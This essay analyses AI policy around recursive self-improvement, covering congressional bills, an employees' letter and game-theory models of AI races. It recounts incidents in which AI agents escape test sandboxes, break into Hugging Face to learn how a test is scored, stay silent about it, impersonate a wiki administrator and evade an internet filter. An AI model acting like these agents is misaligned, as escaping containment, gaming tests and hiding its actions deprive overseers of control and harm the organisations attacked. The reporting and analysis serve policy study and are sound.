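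That is one journalist's impression, and at least two members of Congress were already working on the problem. On 4 June the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft law, announced in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). ArcaMax reports that the draft covered catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model would get around human oversight. Developers that broke its safety rules could have been fined up to $1 million a day, and licensed outside organisations would have checked their compliance twice a year.

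Some legislators understood the danger of internal deployment before any agent had broken into Hugging Face. Trump preferred a voluntary approach. In June he signed an order creating a process that let developers share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives the company's account. OpenAI had made GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, then gave them a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected their closed test environment to outside files. They used it to reach a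 machine with internet access, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke in.

METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* adds that no agent alerted a researcher, and that the developer didn't notice the attack until one of the targets began tracking it.

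Other cases soon became public. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations from outside test environments, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked a company after a configuration error. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how the OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki created an account under its administrator's name, with one letter replaced by an identical-looking Cyrillic one. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because he thinks it makes software sound like a person and hides the real issues.

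These incidents were containment failures in which models pursued a goal too hard and got past weak barriers. None of the agents had designed a better AI, but the incidents are indirectly relevant to RSI because a lab that can't keep its agents inside a test has less reason to trust them with its research.

### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of ...". They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone.

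Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, despite that headline. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi thinks this helped win so many signatures, because people could agree to prepare a way to slow down without agreeing on when to use it.

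Their personal comments show how much they still disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted to coordinate a slowdown. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

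John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed the request to help create "common knowledge". In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in a game like Conitzer's, where each player would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. If a researcher at Anthropic privately favours a slowdown but thinks OpenAI's researchers would laugh at the idea, seeing that OpenAI's chief scientist has signed the same request gives her more reason to expect that OpenAI would slow down too.

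The letter is also the best example of openness helping AI workers to act. Because the companies had already said publicly how close automated research was, their employees could publish a statement about it without leaking anything.

Signing carried little risk for them, though, since their employers agreed and some of their bosses had signed too. They addressed the government and asked nothing of the companies. Schulman said he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved, but he was speaking only for himself.

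The attack on Hugging Face probably did not prompt the letter, which does not mention it, and gathering more than a thousand signatures usually takes longer than a week. The attack did affect how Altman spoke. In a podcast interview reported by Gold, he said the escaped models raised long-term questions, and that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" itself.

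### Bills in Congress

By the autumn, members of Congress were proposing laws that explicitly mentioned self-improving AI. The table lists the most relevant proposals.

| Proposal (2026) | What it would do | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of 4 June | Cover catastrophic risk from internal use | Published before the July attack |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Require published safety plans that cover internal use | Grew out of the June draft |
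| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Have a federal body track AI self-improvement | Sponsors cite the employees' letter |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Sponsors cite the incidents and the companies' own statements |
| Human Control Over AI Act, announced in September | Ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist | Sponsor cites talks with safety nonprofits |

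Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan and undergo a yearly independent audit. Crowell & Moring add that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could therefore halt a model that no customer had ever used, which it could not do under rules that apply only at release.

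The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* compares the bill with the June draft. The sponsors had cut the bill's deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and most of its definitions of a serious incident did not require anyone to have been harmed. The attack may have encouraged the shorter deadline, but the main provisions on internal use predated the attack.

The employees' letter, Pacing the Frontier, is the clearest case of a public warning leading to a bill. Rep. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, leads the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act with Pat Harrigan, a Republican. Whitesides's office states that the act "responds directly to Pacing the Frontier", which by then had more than 1,300 signatures. Harrigan wants to let NIST, the government's standards institute, track self-improvement capabilities as they develop. Better measurement would help a future government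 decide when to step in, but it would not slow any research.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Casar said the bill targeted RSI, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

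The bill's definition of superintelligence may be too broad. Crowell & Moring list the ability to accelerate AI research among the criteria, and OpenAI and Anthropic both report that today's models do this. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If one such trait were enough to trigger the ban, the progress figures that labs publish could be used against them in court, which would give the labs a strong reason to stop publishing those figures.

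California Democrat Ro Khanna wants to ban models that improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until a federal agency approves the activity. The agency would license the training of frontier models and receive reports from independent auditors inside every lab. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Khanna said he based the plan on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on requests from AI executives.

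Politicians also took up the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Crowell & Moring report that Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, called for a ban on RSI, and that Senator Maria Cantwell wanted developers to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement" promptly.

### What moved the legislators

The timing suggests that the incidents did more than the companies' statements to prompt action in Congress. For about eight months after OpenAI announced its target dates, Congress produced little on self-improving AI beyond the June draft. The more drastic proposals came within about ten weeks of the attack. ExecutiveGov reports that in early September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments.

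But the incidents don't explain why legislators wrote about RSI. An agent that breaks into a website to pass a test gives legislators reason to write laws about break-ins, so those who wanted to ban AI from building AI must have got the idea somewhere else. Several legislators did respond to the break-ins themselves. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed letting victims sue over hacking by AI agents, and Josh Gottheimer proposed security standards for organisations that use agents.

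Sanders and Casar drew part of their case for a new federal agency from the companies' own statements. In their press release, reposted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they say that AI models can now automate research to build smarter AI, and that the companies are "racing ahead" while claiming to recognise the dangers and to want to slow down. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office also cited the companies' promises to halt development if it outpaced their safeguards, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to keep them. OpenAI had in fact paused some training in August, but the companies' statements had given critics a standard to hold them to.

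Common Dreams reports that in November, after Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, posted a warning about superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development. She also asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry.

Khanna could also have heard about RSI from safety nonprofits, which had worried about it for years and would have told him even if the labs had kept quiet. But the nonprofits would then have found it harder to show that RSI was close, because much of the evidence came from figures the labs released or access the labs granted. Sanders and Casar mention no company's target date in their press release, which suggests that OpenAI's deadline of March 2028 mattered less to them than reports of what AI could already do.

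The effect of capability gains is harder to isolate, because everything else depended on them. Without them, a model could not have broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI could not have reported agents doing days of research for each researcher. The incidents probably made legislators pay attention, while the companies, their employees and the nonprofits gave them something more specific to worry about than hacking.

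If the labs had never mentioned recursive self-improvement, the public would probably still have learned of the intrusion, because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it itself. But Congress might well have treated the intrusion as a cybersecurity problem, tightened the rules for testing agents, and left automated research alone.

### Foreign governments and the White House

Officials abroad also began to use the companies' term. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, reports that in September Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, urged countries to press companies to limit their use of RSI at once, until research had made it safe. Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the same limits. He also welcomed a joint call from several heads of state for control of frontier AI and an international body to govern it. But few of the most advanced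 labs are outside the United States and China, so other governments can do little without those two countries.

Trump welcomed the talk of superintelligence. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he was "not going to stifle growth" of something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and promised to encourage superintelligence instead of reining it in. Common Dreams reports that he also ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents, because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. The article concludes that he did not know "superintelligence" had a technical meaning. Trump, the most powerful person in the audience, heard an attractive brand name rather than the danger that defenders of openness assume people will hear when a company describes its goal.

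The CBS poll shows public support for his argument that the United States must stay ahead of China, but 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI.

A week after the speech, Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report from December, the accord relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. It leaves room for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The companies had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord added a public commitment to the president but no penalty for breaking it.

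The employees had asked for an international effort, and the closest thing to one came from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. Axios reported in September that the two countries had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. This channel could stop an escaped agent from causing a military crisis. To pace automated research, the two countries would also need a way to check what each other's data centres are doing. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify this for a future agreement.

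### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's own decisions slowed its work more visibly than any government action did. It halted reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI halted work again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training had evaded a filter on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Pointer notes.

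OpenAI paused in September because of what its own agents had done, whichever account of the pause is right. No outside body had ordered the company to stop, and Pachocki's essay, with its promise to withhold scaling "as needed", had not led it to pause either. These pauses support the view that incidents change companies' behaviour more readily than warnings do. Anthropic's November delay is the main exception, since no incident forced it.

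The effect on risk is harder to judge. OpenAI had time to strengthen its controls, but most of the computing power it took from Astra-class training in August went to other models. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company can make itself safer this way without giving others much time to prepare.

### Whether the law reaches research inside the labs

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the strongest American rule on internal deployment, in September 2025, before OpenAI set its target dates. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also regularly summarize their assessments of that risk for the state's emergency services office, but the public doesn't see the summaries. SB 53 covers models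 that only a company's staff can use, but it doesn't limit how much research those models may do.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten to follow California's approach, so it probably places similar duties on internal use.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act is less clear. It applies mainly once a company puts a model on the European market. One of its recitals (explanatory notes at the front of the law) exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. A lab could argue that its research agents fit that description, while a regulator could answer that they are essential to the next product. Another recital lists models "training other models" among the risks to consider, so European legislators had thought of the problem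 before the companies gave dates for it.

The best-known American guidance on AI risk is a voluntary framework from NIST. National Law Review points out that most such frameworks assume a person can observe an AI system, evaluate it and intervene. That assumption failed during the July attack.

Some people think the proposed laws would go too far. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity supports laws everywhere to stop AI from controlling the development of its successors without practical human oversight. But he fears that legislators will treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, though developers have long done this, and will block progress in fields such as medicine. His worry has some basis, since the Sanders bill could cover ordinary coding assistants. But a narrower law would require somebody to decide when human oversight has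 stopped being practical, and a lab could keep a person nominally in charge well past that point.

Trahan has tried to deal with this through disclosure. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that in November she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, which would give the government more information without banning anything. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

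She may still need Republicans. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the outgoing Congress declined to pass laws restricting AI. Democrats take over in January 2027 with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and everyone voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. WPXI reports that in early December legislators still hadn't agreed on which ideas belonged in a final bill, or on whether it should override state laws such as California's.

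## Whether stating the goal sped up the race

When a company says publicly that it is automating AI research, its rivals hear it too and may decide they have to hurry. A warning meant to slow everyone down could therefore speed up the race. Whether it does depends on what the rivals already believed and what they stand to gain by racing.

Suppose two companies each choose between racing towards RSI and holding back. The table gives invented payoffs for one company, and the other faces the same ones.

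| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will race, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from holding back and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. If the rival then announces a target date and the company raises its estimate to 50%, the expected payoff is 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing. The company now races, although it still thinks both would be better off if neither did. Racing has the higher expected payoff whenever the company thinks the chance of its rival racing is above one third.

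An announcement that raises a company's estimate of the chance that its rival will race from 60% to 90% doesn't change the company's decision, because it was already racing. Announcements also make no difference if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, since the company gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Game theorists call this version a prisoner's dilemma and the version in the table a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

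Anyone who thinks OpenAI's target dates set off a race therefore assumes both that the situation is a stag hunt and that rivals were still undecided. Someone who thinks the race was coming anyway can believe either that it is a prisoner's dilemma or that rivals had already made up their minds.

### When a rival's plans matter

In the earlier example from Conitzer's game, the benefit of starting RSI was 1 and the expected damage, *r*, was 1.5. If each project brings its own separate danger, a rival's plans don't affect a player's best choice, because the rival's project does the same damage whether or not the player starts one. A lower *r* can turn this version of the game into a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.75, for example, both players start and each loses 0.5, because holding back alone would mean losing 0.75. Announcing their plans would neither create this dilemma nor resolve it.

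A rival's plans do matter if *r* is above 1 and the dangers overlap completely, so that a second project adds no further risk. Holding back then makes sense only if the chance of the rival starting is at most 1 − 1/*r*. That limit is one third for damage of 1.5, as in the table above, two thirds for damage of 3, and 90% for damage of 10. The more dangerous a company thinks RSI is, the more certain it has to be that its rival will start to justify joining in.

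OpenAI's openness could therefore have made rivals either more or less likely to race. Its target dates gave them more reason to expect a race, but if they believed its warning the following month that the same technology could be catastrophic, they also had more reason to stay out of one.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between separate and overlapping dangers. He illustrates the overlapping case with two tenants who share a house whose builders may have used extremely flammable materials. If they did, one tenant's candles will burn the whole house down, so the other may as well enjoy candles too. Conitzer finds it odd that the tenants would ever reach this point, because they would naturally start by lighting nothing. His best explanation is that both got into the habit of lighting tiny candles, which did no harm, and each still expects the other to light candles now that the shops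 sell only large ones.

He suggests that AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead with less ambitious systems, so they expect everyone to push ahead with RSI. If he is right, companies had already come to expect a race from years of product releases before anyone announced a date.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of how much safety competitors in an AI race would give up to win. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so the more safety a team chooses, the more it slows itself down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability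 1 − *s*.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), which makes the risk of disaster 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. Two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5 each choose a safety level of 0.75, so the risk is 25%.

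Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk rises when teams learn more. Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these risks of disaster:

| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

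When everyone knows both teams' capabilities, the stronger team's lead limits how much safety it can choose. At *e* = 1, a lead of 0.6 lets it choose a safety level of 0.6. Teams that discover they are almost level are in much more danger, because a lead of only 0.1 forces the stronger team to cut safety to 0.1 to stay in front, and the race then ends in disaster nine times out of ten.

The largest increases in risk in the table come when teams learn their own strength. Modern labs test their own models constantly, so labs that kept quiet would still be in the middle column, where each team knows its own strength but not its rival's. Compared with that column, full disclosure adds two percentage points of risk in the first row and about eight in the second, but removes 14 in the third, where the teams care less about losing. The model is therefore a weak argument for secrecy between labs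 that already know what their own systems can do, even though it is usually taken to show that information is dangerous.

The result also depends on the rule that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) relaxed that rule in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. If competitors learn that they are far apart, they may compete less, but if they learn that they are close, they may cut corners. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are highly decisive. In ordinary AI development they often aren't, because a lab slightly ahead can lose its place when a training run fails or a rival gets more chips. Full RSI might change that if a lab could use a small lead to build a larger one, so the older result may describe a future race better than the present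 one.

### Whether a stated aim counts as knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* is about knowledge of capabilities. Its model assumes that every team is racing and knows the others are too, so in the model, rivals would learn nothing new from a company's announcement that it is pursuing RSI. A target date is a partial exception, since it hints at what the company thinks it can do. The model applies more directly to progress figures, such as OpenAI's success rates on research tasks or METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace.

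This is awkward for defenders of openness, because outsiders need progress figures more than statements of aims. Legislators can use those figures to judge how soon to act, but a rival lab could also learn from them that it is only slightly behind.

Publishing methods carries a different risk from stating the goal. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes AI research with a number much like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. If the number is above 1, an improvement in AI's research ability leads to further improvements faster than research gets harder, and the gains build on each other. If it is below 1, the gains fade. Suppose two labs each have a value of 0.8 on their own, and each passes on improvements that add 0.3 to the other's. By Burtsev's formula, the value for the pair is 1.1, so gains build across the two labs even though they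 would fade in either lab alone. A published training method might add a great deal to that 0.3, while a press release about an aim adds nothing.

### New competitors

A stated goal can also draw new companies into the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the number of teams affects the risk more than what the teams know about each other. With *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 25% to 70% if nobody knows any capabilities, and to 75% in the other two cases.

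Some companies now exist mainly to pursue RSI. Conitzer lists Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop among the companies working on it. The large labs' announcements may have encouraged their founders, or the founders may have just noticed that AI had become good at programming, but we can't tell which from the companies' existence alone.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (May 2026), reaches a similar conclusion about the number of firms. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each spends a larger share on speed as more firms enter. Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they keep racing. In an interview published by UChicago Harris (2026), Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm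 whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make a catastrophe more likely above the critical number of firms, but less likely below it, where firms that expect to benefit from AGI spend enough of the money on safety. An announcement that attracts both competitors and money could therefore do more harm than one that attracts only money.

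The economists find that if one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down as well. By the same reasoning, a convincing commitment to go faster should presumably speed them up. OpenAI's target date is a weak commitment to go faster, because OpenAI says it might totally fail to meet it. An order for hundreds of thousands of chips is a much stronger one, and competitors would probably hear about it even if OpenAI never explained what the chips were for.

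Announcements affect only part of the pressure to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides that pressure into three components: impatience for future profits, the share of the danger that falls on others, and competition with rivals. Learning of a rival's plans gives a lab new reason to worry about competition, but the lab was already impatient for profits and already disregarding most of the danger, which falls on others.

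### Race rhetoric

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of talking about AI as a race. They worried that such talk would encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. In the 2013 model's terms, race rhetoric raises enmity, because it leads people to believe that a rival's success would be a disaster. With two teams, µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, raising enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from zero to 50%.

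In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he thinks this has already happened. He doesn't believe superintelligence is coming, but argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. He calls the OpenAI experiments that led to the attack on Hugging Face reckless, and blames this mindset for them. His explanation is plausible, though an ordinary company in a hurry could also have built a weak test environment.

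Most AI race rhetoric in the United States has been about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies and defence circles noticed at once. This is the best historical example of a country alarming a rival by announcing a goal with a target date. In the following years, officials and contractors cited China's ambitions when they asked for more military AI, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

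The plan also gave people an argument for other things they already wanted. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restrictions on American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. Opponents of a California bill on safety testing used the same argument in 2024. Much of the effect of a rival's stated aim may come from making it easier for people at home to argue for speed.

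A company can create pressure to race by claiming that a rival is racing, even if the rival has said nothing. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In the two-company game, a false report that the other side is racing changes a listener's choice the same way a true one would, so a company that says nothing about its plans makes it easier for others to invent them.

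### What the labs responded to

If labs' statements drove the race to automate AI research, rival labs should have changed their plans after those statements and cited them as the reason. If useful coding agents drove it, the labs' efforts should have grown as the agents improved.

The order of events mostly supports the second explanation. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In May 2025, Google DeepMind was using a system called AlphaEvolve to design algorithms, according to *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times. AlphaEvolve changed how Google spreads work across its data centres, which saved 0.7% of its computing power worldwide. It also found a faster way to do a basic calculation, which sped up the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. OpenAI did not announce its target dates until October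 2025. Google was therefore using AI to improve its own AI about five months before OpenAI's announcement, and 17 months before Sergey Brin reportedly talked about an "RSI treadmill".

An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, shows that using AI to improve AI depends little on any company's strategy and is useful even without a race. Karpathy, who was working independently at the time and has since joined Anthropic, had spent months reducing the training time of a small chatbot to just over two hours. In March 2026 he gave the job to an AI agent called Autoresearch, which cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes within a week. The agent made ordinary adjustments that Karpathy had missed, such as better starting values.

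Anthropic's own use of AI followed the same pattern. Claude's share of the company's merged code rose steeply after Claude Code came out. A rival's announcement might persuade managers to encourage the use of a tool, but it would not make the tool's code good enough to merge.

METR's assessment of Anthropic offers a rough further check, because its dividing line, October 2025, happens to be the month of OpenAI's announcement. If Anthropic had reacted by racing harder, its computing power should have been among the first things to change, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Anthropic could still have moved staff or shifted its priorities because of OpenAI, but METR's finding leaves less for such a reaction to explain.

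The companies' stated reasons for relaxing their caution also concern what rivals can do, and none of them requires a rival to have announced anything. OpenAI's exception to its safety requirements depends on what a competitor releases, and Anthropic's revised policy depends on whether Anthropic has a significant lead. Pachocki's reason for pursuing RSI is to stay at the frontier, and Anthropic has made a similar argument about losing to rivals.

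Companies' explanations of their own decisions are weak evidence, though, because a lab that had changed course in response to OpenAI's dates would gain nothing by admitting it. A rival's aims are also hard to separate from its capabilities when a company is trying to predict what that rival will do. To judge whether it will still have a lead in a year, Anthropic has to guess how fast OpenAI will move, and OpenAI's published target is one of the few clues it has.

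Labs certainly pay attention to what they hear about their rivals, as OpenAI did with the rumour about Anthropic's mathematics and Altman did with Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support for slowing down too. The same people probably notice each other's target dates. But neither the rumour nor the promise shows that a lab sped up because a rival named a distant goal, since the rumour was about something a system had supposedly already done and the promise was easy to copy.

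The usefulness of agents is enough to explain why every lab automated so much of its programming. It explains less well why a lab would aim for a system that runs its own research projects, since a lab could choose to stop at capable assistants. If OpenAI's announcement affected its rivals, it probably did so by making it harder for them to plan on stopping there. No measurement of code or compute would detect that effect, and it could become more important as agents get closer to running their own research.

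### Chinese developers

China is a partial test of this question, because its developers heard the American announcements but work under different conditions. If announcements were enough to make a rival join the race, we would expect Chinese companies to have adopted the same goal and put comparable resources into it.

Transformer reports that several Chinese companies took up a similar goal, at least in words. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because of limits on what they can buy and partly because the government wants them to. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt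 that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think an AI needs a body that can act in the world.

The Chinese government's main AI strategy, AI+, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, which commits it to very little. Transformer also finds no concerted government effort to centralize computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require.

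Years of American talk about winning the race had not produced a matching Chinese programme by the spring of 2026. This is evidence that such statements did not have a strong effect, but American export controls make that evidence weaker. A Chinese lab that wanted to respond to OpenAI's targets would have had trouble buying enough advanced chips, so it might have focused on efficiency whatever it thought of recursive self-improvement. Published plans would also omit any secret programme.

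Washington's reaction to DeepSeek suggests more clearly that capability, rather than stated goals, sped up the race. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the same day that Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. A working Chinese model prompted new calls for deregulation, whereas the DeepSeek chief executive's earlier talk of AGI had attracted much less notice.

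American statements may have weakened Chinese advocates of caution more than they changed Chinese research plans. In the summer of 2025, during a conference in Shanghai, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, heard a Chinese participant say that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one person's remark, but a stated goal could speed up a race in this way, by weakening the people who argue against it, even if it didn't change any engineer's work.

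*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, shows how bad the contest between the two countries could become if both believed in it. Its simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma: cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. The possibility of decisive new weapons or a pre-emptive strike makes the incentives worse. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with Transformer's writer on the research behind the article, calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", because governments that act on it could make it true.

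### Whether openness makes a slowdown possible

Defenders of openness reasonably reply that companies can't agree to limit work that none of them admits to doing. The employees' letter on pacing automated research depended on the labs' earlier openness. In the two-company game, an announcement can lower a rival's estimate of the chance that the company will race, as well as raise it. If each company learns that the other would rather hold back, and puts the chance of it racing below one third, both can stop.

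Promises alone are a poor way to reach mutual restraint. In the table at the start of this section, a company that plans to race still gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if the rival races. Whether or not it plans to race, a company therefore wants its rival to hold back, so it would promise restraint either way. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out this problem with stag hunts in 1990. By the same logic, a company that admits to racing is easier to believe, because the admission could provoke its rival into racing. The company must then have another reason to speak openly, perhaps to warn the public or impress investors.

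Fudenberg and Koh worked out when two firms could slow down without trusting each other's promises. In their model, each firm sets its speed at every moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. There is no danger unless at least one firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle. In that case, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk doesn't fall as the gap grows.

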